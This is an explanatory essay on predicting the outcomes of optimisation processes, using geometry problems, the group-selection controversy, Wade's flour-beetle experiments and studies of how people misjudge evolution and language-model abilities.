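# Predicting what an optimisation process will produce from its objective and its search

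## Objectives, options and search: what a forecast needs

An optimisation process generates candidates and keeps or favours those that score higher on some criterion. In natural selection, organisms differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and the variants that leave more copies become common. Engineers use numerical solvers, which are also optimisation processes, to look for the lightest beam or the cheapest route. In neural network training, a program adjusts a huge set of numbers, a little at a time, until the network's outputs come close to what its developers want. Nobody specifies the results of these processes beforehand, so people try to forecast which behaviour will spread in a population, which design the solver will return, or what the trained network will do.

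Forecasts of what an optimisation process will produce often go wrong because forecasters name the result they would have picked themselves. Before the mid-1960s, for example, some biologists expected animals to restrain their breeding and so spare the food supply. A better forecast starts from the objective, which decides what stays; the option space, which is the set of available candidates; and the search, which is how the process gets from one candidate to the next. How much can anyone predict about the result from these three?

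### The terms

The *objective* is the criterion that ranks the candidates, written as a function f that gives each candidate x a score f(x). The *option space* is the set of all candidates that the process could in principle produce. The *global optimum* is the candidate in the option space whose score no other candidate exceeds. Engineers often minimise a function instead of maximising one, which is equivalent to reversing the sign of f.

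Few processes can try every candidate. Most start somewhere and move in steps. The *search dynamics* is the way a process moves, meaning which candidates are one step from the current one and which of those the process accepts. A *local optimum* is a candidate that scores better than all those one step away, so whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the steps as well as on the objective. If the process can take longer or different steps, the same candidate may no longer be a local optimum.

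The ordinary solvers in a widely used MathWorks software package generally find a local optimum, which may not be the global one, according to the company's guide *What Is Global Optimization?*. Which local optimum they find depends on where they start. Each local optimum has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the search reaches it.

Hoffman (2012), in *Contemporary Calculus*, works an example in which the basin is easy to see. An open box is made from an 8-by-15-inch sheet of tin by cutting a square of side x from each corner and folding up the sides. Its volume is f(x) = x(8 − 2x)(15 − 2x). The slope of this function is 4(3x − 5)(x − 6), so the volume rises until x reaches 5/3, falls until x reaches 6, and then rises again. The largest possible box has x = 5/3 and holds about 90.7 cubic inches, because x cannot exceed 4 on a sheet 8 inches wide. A solver that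 has only the formula does not have this limit. If it moves uphill in small steps from anywhere below 6, it settles at 5/3. If it starts above 6, it climbs indefinitely, and by x = 9 it has reached 270 cubic inches, with a length and width that are both negative. The limit on x belongs to the option space and appears nowhere in the objective. OpenStax's *4.7 Applied Optimization Problems*, a section of a free calculus textbook, makes finding the permitted range a separate step in solving such problems.

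Neural-network training has the same parts. A candidate is one complete setting of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. The option space is every possible setting, and the objective measures how well the network's outputs on the training examples match the right answers. *Mesa-Optimization*, a beginner's explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that training works in small steps because it is much easier to find which direction the numbers should change in than to find the right numbers from the start. Training therefore repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in a promising direction, and reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible settings.

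In natural selection, a candidate is a heritable variant, such as one version of a gene, and a step is a mutation or a new combination of existing genes. The "objective" is shorthand for whatever causes some variants to spread rather than others, because natural selection has no mind or goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, points out in his essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) that nobody outside the process decides when to promote a gene, so the gene's own effect must somehow make it more common in the next generation. Benefit to the animals that a rattlesnake would otherwise bite, however large, therefore cannot explain the rattle.

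Researchers disagree about what counts as optimisation, and Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, describes the terminology as still unsettled. The definition given above is close to what Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls selection, in which a process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Demski contrasts this with control. A heat-seeking missile gets one flight and cannot sample the alternatives, so every correction on the way counts. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system by its tendency to move predictably from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley fits that definition, though it generates and compares no alternatives.

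Under any definition of optimisation, a forecast needs an objective that is identified independently of the result. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes that a person could take whatever a system did and declare that the system was optimising for exactly that outcome. The group does not think this seriously threatens its definitions, but an objective inferred this way cannot be used to forecast the outcome. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a stricter test, which is whether describing a system as an optimiser improves predictions. If a coin always comes up heads, adding that it "wants" heads improves no prediction. The description helps when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome without being able to predict the intermediate steps in detail.

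### Forty metres of fence

A gardener has 40 metres of fence and wants to enclose the largest possible area. The objective is the area in square metres, and it will stay the same while the options change.

Suppose first that the garden must be a rectangle in an open field. If one side is x metres long, the side next to it is 20 − x, and the area is x(20 − x), which equals 100 − (x − 10)². The squared term is never negative, so the area is greatest when that term is zero, at x = 10. The best rectangle is therefore a 10 by 10 metre square, with an area of 100 square metres.

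If the fence can take any shape, a regular hexagon with the same perimeter encloses about 115 square metres, a regular twelve-sided figure about 124, and a circle about 127. The circle is the best possible shape. By the isoperimetric inequality, a closed curve of length L encloses an area of at most L²/(4π), and only a circle encloses that much. *Formalizing the Classical Isoperimetric Inequality in the Two-Dimensional Case* (Samarakkody, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the bound and recounts how long mathematicians took to prove it. Zenodorus showed around 200 BCE that the circle encloses more area than any regular polygon of equal perimeter. In 1838 Jakob Steiner found a way to reshape any other figure so that it encloses more area with the same perimeter, but he did not prove that a best figure exists, which his argument requires. Without that step, the same reasoning would show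 that 1 is the largest whole number, because squaring any whole number larger than 1 gives a larger one still. Karl Weierstrass completed the proof around 1870.

If a long straight wall can serve as one side of the garden, the fence only has to form the other three. Hoffman solves this version with 80 feet of fence, and the same method works for 40 metres. The two sides that meet the wall each have length y, which leaves 40 − 2y for the side parallel to it. The area is y(40 − 2y), or 200 − 2(y − 10)², which is largest when y = 10, so the best rectangle is 10 by 20 metres and encloses 200 square metres.

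A semicircle against the wall does better, with about 255 square metres, and this is the largest area possible. If the wall were a mirror, the garden and its reflection would form one closed figure with a boundary of 80 metres. The isoperimetric inequality limits the area of that figure to 80²/(4π), about 509 square metres, and the garden is half of it. Only a circle reaches this limit, so only a semicircle gives the garden its maximum area.

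The enclosed area has risen from 100 to 127 to 200 to 255 square metres, although the gardener's objective has not changed. Someone who knew the objective perfectly but didn't know about the wall would have forecast a circle in the middle of the field, which encloses only half the area that was possible.

Changing the objective also changes the answer. Mathematicians often call the fence problem Dido's problem, after the legendary founder of Carthage, who bought as much land as she could enclose with strips of a single oxhide. Musielak (2023), in *Dido's Problem*, finds no semicircle in the ancient accounts and traces the mathematical version to a lecture that the physicist Lord Kelvin gave in 1893. Kelvin pointed out that if some of the land was worth more, Dido should have bent her line to take in more of the valuable part, even if that made the total area smaller. The same is true for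 the gardener if the ground within 5 metres of the wall is worth 3 per square metre and the rest is worth 1. The 10 by 20 rectangle, with its long side on the wall, is then worth 400. A strip 5 metres deep and 30 metres long is worth 450, the most that any rectangle can reach, though its area is only 150 square metres.

The search also matters. Suppose the gardener starts in the open field with a 4 by 16 rectangle and follows a fixed routine of lengthening one pair of sides by a metre, shortening the other pair by a metre, and keeping the change if the area grows. The area rises from 64 to 75, 84, 91, 96, 99 and 100, and the routine stops there because another step would reduce it to 99. These steps can never bend the fence into a circle or make use of a wall, even if there is a usable one a few metres away. The 10 by 10 square is the global optimum among free-standing rectangles, but only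 a local optimum in the larger option space. A forecaster who knew the routine would predict the square exactly, while one who reasoned from the best available option would predict the semicircle and overestimate the area by about 155 square metres.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay also gives a measure of how selective a result is. The measure uses a *preference ordering*, a particular person's or process's ranking of outcomes from best to worst. To calculate it, find the share of the option space that ranks at least as high as the outcome achieved. The base-two logarithm of one over that share is the optimisation power, in bits. If the gardener picked x uniformly at random between 0 and 20, one free-standing rectangle in ten would enclose 99 square metres or more, so reaching 99 takes about 3.3 bits. Only one in a hundred would enclose 99.99 or more, so reaching that takes about 6.6 bits. The same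 garden would get a different number with another option space or another way of picking at random.

### Liking an outcome and finding a structure elegant

People who forecast an optimisation process often find the predicted result beautiful, which can mean two things. One is that they like the outcome, perhaps because it is harmonious or fair. Yudkowsky's essay on evolutionary theory describes someone who builds a toy world of foxes and rabbits for fun. If the foxes ate all the rabbits and then starved, the builder would be annoyed and would tinker until the two populations stayed in balance. The builder's preference for balance is separate from the question of whether balance affects which foxes leave the most cubs.

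The other meaning is finding a structure formally elegant, in the sense of simple or symmetric. A gardener can find a circle elegant in this way and still dislike round plots because they are awkward to dig and divide. The mathematician Leonhard Euler expected this kind of order throughout nature. In a passage from 1744 that Musielak quotes, he reasoned that because the universe is perfect and the work of the wisest Creator, everything that happens in it must show some rule of maximum or minimum.

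A forecaster who relies on a sense of elegance can choose the wrong figure. Having seen the square win in the open field, they might expect a square to be best against the wall too. But with 40 metres of fence on three sides, a square encloses about 178 square metres, which is 22 fewer than the 10 by 20 rectangle. That rectangle and its reflection in the wall form a 20 by 20 square, so the solution does have the symmetry the forecaster expected, but in a larger figure they had not considered.

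## Predicting what one would choose oneself

*Anthropomorphic optimism* is Yudkowsky's name for predicting that another process will produce whatever ranks high in one's own preference ordering. His main example, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* and again in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), is the belief that predators hold back from breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. He attributes this belief to three biologists, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton. Wynne-Edwards defended the idea in a long book in 1962 and in later papers, which readers can compare with Yudkowsky's account of the mistake.

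### What Wynne-Edwards expected of predators

Wynne-Edwards (1964), in *Population Control in Animals*, proposed that animals keep their numbers fairly steady through social behaviour that limits reproduction, and so avoid overexploiting their food. He gave his reasons in a paper presented at a conference in New York in November 1966 and printed in Glass (1968), *Biology and Behavior*.

The paper starts with arithmetic about wolves. On the Scottish island of Rhum, people had been able to kill a sixth of the roughly 1,500 red deer every year without changing the size of the herd. Wynne-Edwards assumed that wolves, which no longer live there, could once have taken about the same share, or one deer in 2,000 on an average day. Many wolves together could easily kill more, but the herd would then shrink and feed fewer wolves in later years. Similarly, an aspen takes perhaps 20 years to reach a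 useful size and a beaver can fell it within an hour, so beavers that want a lasting supply should cut no more than one stem in 7,000 a day. At that rate the forest always looks inexhaustible, even though the beavers are using all of its growth.

Wynne-Edwards concluded that animals need a limit that takes effect while food still looks plentiful. He thought territories and social rank provided one, because they make animals compete for a place in the habitat instead of for the food itself. Many of the losers do not breed, so the population stays below the level at which it would damage its food supply. He wrote that it "seems certain" that this need to hold back is why so many animals have evolved to limit their own numbers.

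A forest manager could use the arithmetic to decide how many trees to cut, but it does not show that a beaver which cuts twice its share leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours. Wynne-Edwards himself compared the problem to overfishing, noting that people understand its folly but do not always accept the restrictions needed to prevent it. He expected wolves to show the restraint that someone in charge of a whole fishery would choose, but fishing crews responsible only for their own catch often choose otherwise.

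According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4*, Wynne-Edwards knew that less prudent animals might do better within a group, but thought that selection between groups would easily outweigh their advantage. In *group selection*, a population changes because some groups survive or found new groups more often than others. Groups that ate too much would die out, and the descendants of prudent groups would move into the empty territory.

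Allee and his colleagues at Chicago came to group selection by a different route. *The Chicago school of ecology's evolutionary superorganism and the Clements-Wright connection* traces the version in their textbook to the geneticist Sewall Wright, whose view of natural selection was central to the evolutionary theory of the time. Allee's group could therefore point to a theory that leading biologists accepted. But according to the same paper, a current reader will find the textbook's group-selectionist story "blatantly wrong".

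### Williams's reply

The sharpest criticism came from George C. Williams in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. In the 1950s Williams had heard the Chicago ecologist A. E. Emerson lecture on "beneficial death", which included the theory that ageing evolved to remove worn individuals and make room for the young. He later recalled deciding that if this was acceptable biology, he would prefer another calling. His book argues that biologists should attribute an adaptation to no higher level of organisation than the evidence demands. They should first ask whether selection among alternative genes within a population can explain it, and consider the good of the group only if it can't. Williams thought they would almost never need to look beyond a pair of parents and their offspring.

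Suppose a bird can lay up to nine eggs, and each extra egg lowers every chick's chance of survival by 0.1 because the parents can carry only so much food. If a chick's chance of survival in a nest of n eggs is 1 − n/10, the expected number of survivors is n(1 − n/10). This is highest at five eggs, which give 2.5 survivors on average, compared with 0.9 for nine. A bird that lays five therefore leaves more descendants than one that lays nine, even though it seems to be sparing the food supply.

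Yudkowsky makes the same point in an addendum to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, with the example that four big eggs do better than eight small ones. A reader had objected that rabbits under stress reabsorb their fetuses, which looks like restraint. Yudkowsky replied that delaying reproduction to have more offspring over one's own lifetime is different from giving it up to benefit others. He added that Williams had shown that the observed cases closely match what is best for the individual.

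A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by adding an egg to the nest. With larger clutches, parents should raise more young over their lives if they were holding back for the group, and fewer if they already lay the best number for themselves. Comparing crowded and sparse populations is less informative. Ryder's *A Possible Factor in the Evolution of Clutch Size in Ross' Goose* explains that Wynne-Edwards's theory predicts larger clutches where a population is depleted and smaller ones as density rises. But individual selection can predict the same pattern, since each pair in a sparse population may find more food.

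Wynne-Edwards's most detailed evidence came from red grouse, which his group at Aberdeen had studied for ten years. Males compete for territories on the moor each autumn. Of every 100 birds alive in an average August, about 63 died before the following spring, and 56 of those had no established place. Numbers also followed the quality of the food. When the researchers fertilised 16 hectares of heather, the breeding population rose from three pairs to six, while an untreated area next to it showed no change.

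These observations show that social competition decides which grouse breed, but not that any grouse restrains itself. When researchers shot territory owners, subordinate males usually took over the empty ground and became sexually active. A subordinate male given a testosterone implant could win a territory from established males. A bird that breeds as soon as it gets the chance has lost a contest, and the winner gains directly by keeping it out. Individual selection can explain the behaviour of both winners and losers without any benefit to the moor's population as a whole.

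A laboratory experiment in the same paper is also less favourable to Wynne-Edwards than he thought. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson destroyed 99 per cent of the adult blowflies in a population each day as they emerged, and the population survived. Wynne-Edwards took this as a sign of an enormous reserve of fecundity. By his figures, the flies' average lifespan doubled, the daily number of larvae hatched per female rose by half, and larval survival rose 38-fold. Together these multiply to an increase of about 114 times, close to the hundredfold rise that Nicholson calculated. Only a factor of 1.5 came from females producing more larvae each day. Most of the increase came from better larval survival, which is not what one would expect if the adults had been restraining their reproduction.

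The idea that social behaviour regulates populations persisted after the theory behind it lost support. *Territory economics and population stability* (von Schantz, 1991) examined the idea from the standpoint of individual selection. One proposed criterion for social regulation was that animals defend more resources than they need to survive and reproduce. Von Schantz likened this criterion to an earlier model of oversized territories and argued that such a model is incompatible with optimality theory, which explains behaviour by its costs and benefits to the animal.

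### From a preference to a forecast

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky explains why competent biologists would expect restraint, starting with how people think of solutions. Suppose that a tribe expects a food shortage. Someone may suggest that each couple stop at one child. Nobody will suggest hopping everywhere on one leg, or having as many children as possible and then eating each other's, especially the girls. Yudkowsky's first premise is that a brain is a search process that generates options that rank high in its owner's preferences.

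His second premise is that most options that would rank low never come to mind. For example, a person does not consider hopping on one leg and then reject it. A brain that examined every possible action would never finish, so leaving out the bad ones is part of what makes it efficient. The drawback is that people do not notice what they have left out.

The third premise is that an option's rank depends on who or what is ranking it. A gene that leads animals to breed fully and eat the young of others can spread quickly through a population, while one that leads them to forgo breeding for everyone's benefit tends to disappear. When the biologist Michael Wade later selected groups of beetles for low numbers of adults, the beetles evolved to eat more eggs and larvae. People considering the tribe's problem would put that outcome near the bottom of their list or leave it out.

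A forecaster therefore thinks of options according to their own preferences, then looks among them for the one the process would rank highest. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, the forecaster thinks of the ten they like best, and the process's ranking is unrelated to the forecaster's preferences. If the forecaster predicts their own favourite, it will on average stand about 500th in the process's ranking. If they instead compare all ten by the process's criterion, the best of them will on average stand about 91st. This is a large improvement, but the chance that the process's top outcome is among the ten is still only 1 in 100.

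Forecasters often judge the ten unfairly because they find an argument for their favourite. Yudkowsky describes this second stage in *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007), claiming that people can argue from practically any goal to practically any action. Someone who wants everyone to have a laptop might persuade themselves that this goal justifies a million-dollar jewelled laptop, though the same money would ship 5,000 cheap ones. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved this skill because their ancestors gained from convincing the tribe that its interests required whatever they themselves wanted. He gives no evidence for that history, but his point about forecasting does not depend on it.

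If a biologist said, "I would build predators to restrain themselves, so evolution will too," colleagues would see the mistake at once. Group selection provided an argument that seemed to be based on how evolution works instead of on what the biologist would choose. In Yudkowsky's account, the biologists kept their conclusion and replaced the argument for it, which hid the mistake. In human politics, such an argument can make its conclusion come true, because people may hear it and change what they do, but it has no effect on which genes spread among foxes.

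Wynne-Edwards does sometimes argue from what would be good to what must be so. In the paper in Glass's volume, he calls it "clearly desirable" that socially successful animals should also be those best able to survive real dangers. He then says it "seems safe to assume" that horns and plumes cannot grow so large that they endanger their owners in an emergency, but offers no measurements to support this. He also writes approvingly that animals can signal superiority in "far less barbarous ways" than by showing savage weapons, for instance by singing.

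### How well the explanation holds up

The second premise does not fit Wynne-Edwards as well as Yudkowsky supposes. In the same paper, he mentions that guppies in an aquarium, given enough food, limit their numbers to suit the size of the tank by eating the surplus young. So he had thought of cannibalism, but he presented it as one more way for a population to control itself and did not ask what a guppy gains by eating the young. In terms of the calculation above, the ugly option was among the ten he considered, but he misjudged it.

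Wynne-Edwards's forecast was less pleasant than Yudkowsky makes it sound. *Fake Optimization Criteria* sums it up as voluntary restraint and enough food for everyone. Wynne-Edwards wrote that social pressures condemn part of each generation to die early without offspring, and more than half of the grouse he studied failed to get a place and died. Few people would choose such a life for the animals. If a preference misled him, it was probably a liking for order in the population as a whole, where he saw stable numbers and a lasting food supply.

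Yudkowsky also claims that the group selectionists began with a beautiful picture of nature and looked for a mechanism afterwards. That is a conjecture about their thinking, and they could have started from something else. Allee's group had Wright's theory. Wynne-Edwards cited decades of experiments in which confined animals, from flour beetles to rodents, regulated their own numbers. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that elephants and lions have few young at a time compared with frogs and spiders, a real pattern that needs an explanation.

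Williams, whose side won, also had strong tastes. Emerson's lecture disgusted him, and he wrote to the ornithologist David Lack that part of Wynne-Edwards's book had made him wonder whether he had fallen for an elaborate joke. Neither his dislike of the theory nor Wynne-Edwards's fondness for it showed whether it was true. Williams did better because his rule required an explanation of how a trait would spread, and there rarely was one for restraint that benefited the group.

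Some biologists rejected Wynne-Edwards's theory early, so the case against it does not rest only on hindsight. In an interview for Web of Stories, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith recalls a long talk in Oxford with Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, in which all four agreed that Wynne-Edwards's ideas were interesting but basically false. The talk came before Maynard Smith's paper on the subject, which *Nature* published in 1964, more than a decade before Wade reported his results. He was recalling the talk long afterwards, and although the four ruled out restraint, he does not say that any of them expected cannibalism. Yudkowsky calls the beetles' cannibalism "massively obvious in retrospect", but he does not name anyone who predicted it.

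One episode is also weak evidence for a general tendency, especially when the person telling it chose it because the forecast failed. To estimate how much liking an outcome distorts predictions, one would also have to count the welcome forecasts that came true and the unwelcome ones that turned out wrong. Even this failure is not fully documented. Yudkowsky says that observation settled the dispute because the predators did not restrain their breeding, but adds that he has forgotten which species they were.

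Biologists have not entirely settled the question either. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, published in 2022, describes it as controversial whether animals that feed on living resources show altruism. It presents a new model of how prudence could evolve, in which prudent consumers persist longer than very inefficient or very aggressive ones. If restraint does evolve this way in some food webs, Wynne-Edwards was right about those cases. But it would evolve because populations differ in how soon they die out, which a forecaster could try to measure, and not because a balanced ecosystem is appealing.

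People can also guess correctly because the same constraints apply to them and to the process. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outcomes in the earlier calculation would starve the animal before it bred, so they come last in both the forecaster's ranking and natural selection's. The forecaster's ten options then come from the remaining 100. Even if the two rankings are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the ten include the top outcome rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the best of the ten is on average about 9th in natural selection's ranking instead of 91st.

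Human preferences are sometimes part of the objective. Dog breeders keep the puppies they like, and builders install air conditioning because buyers will pay for it. Someone who shares the breeders' or buyers' tastes can use their own tastes as evidence about the result. Yudkowsky's claim that there was no reason to expect natural selection to match human aesthetics is plausible for foxes and rabbits, but a forecaster has to check whether the same is true of each new process.

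*Seq Rerun Contaminated by Optimism*, a short notice about another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, advises people to avoid, as far as possible, situations in which optimistic thinking suggests the ideas they consider. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* is a little less strict. In it, Yudkowsky accepts that an idea from a bad source, such as one that first occurred to someone because they liked it, can be true. He also accepts that people should in principle be able to weigh the evidence neutrally, though he doubts that they manage it in practice.

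One of his readers objected that mathematicians often feel that a result is right and then work backwards to a proof. Another answered that a valid proof is valid however its author came to look for it, whereas in biology it is easy to collect only the facts that support a favoured conclusion. The biologists could have guarded against this by listing more options before weighing any of them. Asking what would most increase one beetle's share of the next generation, whatever the effect on other beetles, could have led them to the idea that it might eat the others' eggs.

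### Experiments on how people predict evolution and AI

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people expect other processes to work in familiar human ways. Most of this research is about people projecting human purposes or difficulties onto a process, which is related to but different from predicting that the process will produce what they would like.

Andrew Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative Differences Between Naïve and Scientific Theories of Evolution*, asked students about variation, inheritance, adaptation, extinction and other topics. Most of them reasoned as if a whole species gradually transforms to meet its needs. Few consistently described a population in which some individuals leave more offspring than others. Someone who thinks that the species itself adapts will accept a benefit to the species as a sufficient explanation for restraint, and will not ask how a restrained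 individual could outbreed its rivals.

Training reduces this kind of thinking without removing it. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations that attribute purposes to natural things, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The scientists accepted fewer false explanations than students or other adults did. They accepted more when they had to answer quickly, but still answered the control questions accurately. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that people learn to suppress explanations by purpose but keep the tendency to use them.

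People have to guess what an AI model can do from the few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess. They collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a question had been answered and then judging whether the same respondent would get a different question right. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks for language models. People generalised in consistent ways that a statistical model could partly predict, but the language models' successes and failures often did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes mattered a lot, the more capable models of the time, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers had made people confident about other questions that the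 models then got wrong.

In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested the more specific explanation that people assume tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI systems. In their laboratory experiments, participants lowered their estimate of an AI system's overall ability too much after seeing it fail a task that humans find easy, and raised it too much after seeing it succeed at one that humans find hard. Some then made poor decisions about whether to use the system. In their field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, potential users trusted it less after wrong answers that were unlike what a person would say, even when those answers were no less useful than other wrong ones.

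Both studies used models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so their results are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but the problem they describe does not depend on a particular level of ability. Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan (2025) pointed out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can test a person with a few questions only because people tend to misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. The models they tested defined concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to recognise or produce examples of them. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can usually write a verse that follows it, and an examiner who expected the same of these models would often have been wrong.

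## Finding out what is really being selected

A forecaster who sets personal preferences aside can still go wrong by misjudging what the process selects for. The *effective objective* of an optimisation process is whatever actually decides which candidates it keeps, and it can differ from the stated or intended objective. Suppose a poultry breeder wants more eggs and breeds from the hens that lay the most in crowded cages. Some of those hens will have laid more than their neighbours by injuring them, so the breeder is also selecting for aggression. Someone who knows only the stated objective would expect the flock to lay more eggs, but it may lay fewer.

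Wynne-Edwards's expectation that animals restrain their breeding also depends on the claim that group survival matters more to the effective objective than success within groups. A forecaster can check claims like this by estimating a few quantities, and biologists have tested them by changing which animals get to breed.

### When restraint can spread

If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare also feed the cubs of foxes that did not hold back. A gene for restraint can therefore spread only if its benefits go mostly to other carriers. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition as C/B < F_ST, where C is the number of offspring a carrier gives up and B is the number of extra offspring its neighbours can have as a result.

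F_ST measures how much groups differ in their share of restrainers. It is the variance of that share across groups, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the restrainers' share of the whole population. It is 0 when every group has the same mix and 1 when each group contains only restrainers or only non-restrainers.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, and half of the 200 are restrainers. Each animal leaves 1 + p offspring, where p is now the share of restrainers in its own group, except that restrainers leave 0.2 fewer. The table shows the result after one generation when the groups' shares of restrainers differ a lot and when they differ a little.

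| Restrainers at the start | Offspring of restrainers | Offspring of others | Restrainers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80 × 1.6 = 128 | 20 × 1.8 = 36 | 78.0% |
| 20 of 100 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 17.2% |
| **Both groups together** | 148 | 132 | **52.9%** |
| 60 of 100 | 60 × 1.4 = 84 | 40 × 1.6 = 64 | 56.8% |
| 40 of 100 | 40 × 1.2 = 48 | 60 × 1.4 = 84 | 36.4% |
| **Both groups together** | 132 | 148 | **47.1%** |

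Restrainers lose ground in all four groups. When they make up 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, their overall share still rises from 50 to 52.9 per cent, because the group with more restrainers produces 164 offspring and the other only 116. When they make up 60 and 40 per cent, the groups produce 148 and 132 offspring. That difference is too small to make up for the losses within each group, so the restrainers' overall share falls.

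The condition predicts both results. One more restrainer in a group of 100 gives every member 0.01 more offspring, or one more in total, so B is 1. C is 0.2, which makes the threshold 0.2. F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 for the first pair of groups, above the threshold, and 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 for the second, below it. Restrainers would break even if they made up about 72 per cent of one group and 28 per cent of the other.

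Groups rarely differ that much by chance. If animals form groups of n at random, F_ST averages about 1/n, which is 0.01 for groups of 100. The condition then becomes C < B/n, where B/n is the restrainer's own share of the benefit, so restraint spreads only when the restrainer itself gains more than it loses. Restraint that leaves the restrainer worse off can spread only if something else brings restrainers together, such as relatives staying close to one another or a few animals founding each new group.

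It also has to keep doing so. If the two groups in the table never mixed or founded new groups, the restrainers' share would fall in each group every generation, and eventually their overall share would fall too.

Yudkowsky describes a simulation that adds migration. Altruists and selfish animals coexist in it when altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish groups, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20 per cent of the dead. Selfishness takes over completely if the groups have 50 members instead, or if the fitness loss rises to 6 per cent, and completely or almost completely if the benefit to the group is halved. If the loss is more than 10 per cent, altruism can survive only in groups of about five or fewer. Foxes that gave up a large part of their breeding would lose more than 10 per cent, and probably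 more than five foxes share a supply of rabbits.

### Wade's flour beetles

In his beetle experiments of the 1970s, Wade made group size part of the effective objective. He kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and selected among them every 37 days. In one treatment he founded new populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In the control treatment he did not select among populations, so any selection took place among individuals within each one. In a further treatment, populations died out or founded new ones at random. Wade published the main results in *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), followed by longer papers in 1977 and 1979.

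The control populations fell from an average of over 200 adults to near 50, although nobody was selecting for small populations. Wade attributed the fall to individual selection. Individual selection could have this effect by favouring cannibalism, because a beetle that eats eggs gets a meal and removes competitors of its own young. Pointer, Gage and Spurgin (2021) explain in *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* that the extra nutrition can make up for the harm that crowding does to a beetle. An observer who saw only the populations that Wade selected for low numbers might have credited group selection with a decline that would largely have happened anyway.

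Yudkowsky's account of the experiment is simpler than Wade's 1976 paper, which supports only part of it. Yudkowsky writes that the beetles did not restrain their breeding, and that the adults instead adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". In the abstract, Wade attributes the differences between treatments partly to changes in fecundity, developmental time, body weight and cannibalism. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, checked the paper's table and found that adults in the low-selected populations ate eggs and larvae at a lower average rate than the controls did.

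Wade describes differences among the low-selected populations that that average does not show. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls. Others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. His explanation was that there are "many ways to achieve low population size".

Cannibalism therefore increased in some populations, as Yudkowsky says. Lower fecundity evolved in others, although he gives the impression that it did not. Lower fecundity is not necessarily the restraint Wynne-Edwards described, in which animals adjust their breeding to the food supply. A beetle that lays fewer eggs under all conditions may just be less healthy. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae in the table and wondered whether the claim about them came from another paper. Yudkowsky cites only the 1976 paper, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

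Slow development is the response a forecaster would be most likely to miss, and it follows from Wade's decision to count adults at the end of 37 days. Flour beetles take about 30 days to grow from egg to adult, according to Pointer and colleagues, so only eggs laid in roughly the first week could become adults in time. If development took two days longer, only eggs from the first five days would, and the number of new adults would fall by more than a quarter even if the beetles laid just as many eggs and ate none of them. The effective objective was a low count of adults on day 37, which a population could meet by having many beetles that were still pupae.

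The same timing makes it less obvious that eating daughters would help. A larva that dies lowers the next count by one whether it is male or female, because a daughter could not produce adults of her own before then. Losing females would matter only in the following interval, and only if it left fewer egg-layers among the founders.

Wade's criterion also differed from Wynne-Edwards's. Wade selected directly for low numbers, whereas Wynne-Edwards thought that groups with a lasting food supply would outlive the others, and such groups could be large. Wade's experiment therefore does not show what selection for avoiding famine would produce, but it does show that populations can meet even a criterion as simple as a low adult count in several ways. The solution each population reached may have depended on the variants its founders happened to carry.

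### Hens, quail and their cage mates

William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, worked on a problem like the crowded-cages example. Hens that share a cage peck and sometimes kill one another, so farmers trim their beaks, and Muir wanted to breed hens that did not need trimming. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) summarises the results he published in 1996, both alone and with J. V. Craig. Selecting whole families of half-siblings for survival and egg production greatly improved survival in shared cages. According to the paper, individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. The individually selected hens laid fewer eggs in a year, pecked one another's feathers extensively and died more often from pecking and cannibalism, while the group-selected hens had almost perfect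 plumage.

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, a defender of group selection, gives a more dramatic account in ProSocial World. He says that Muir bred one line from the most productive hen in each cage and the other from all the hens in the most productive cages. After six generations, he says, the first method had produced "a nation of psychopaths", while the second had raised egg production by 160 per cent. Muir and colleagues' summary reports the same direction for both results, but it does not describe picking the best hen in each cage and gives no figures for egg production, so those details rest on Wilson's account.

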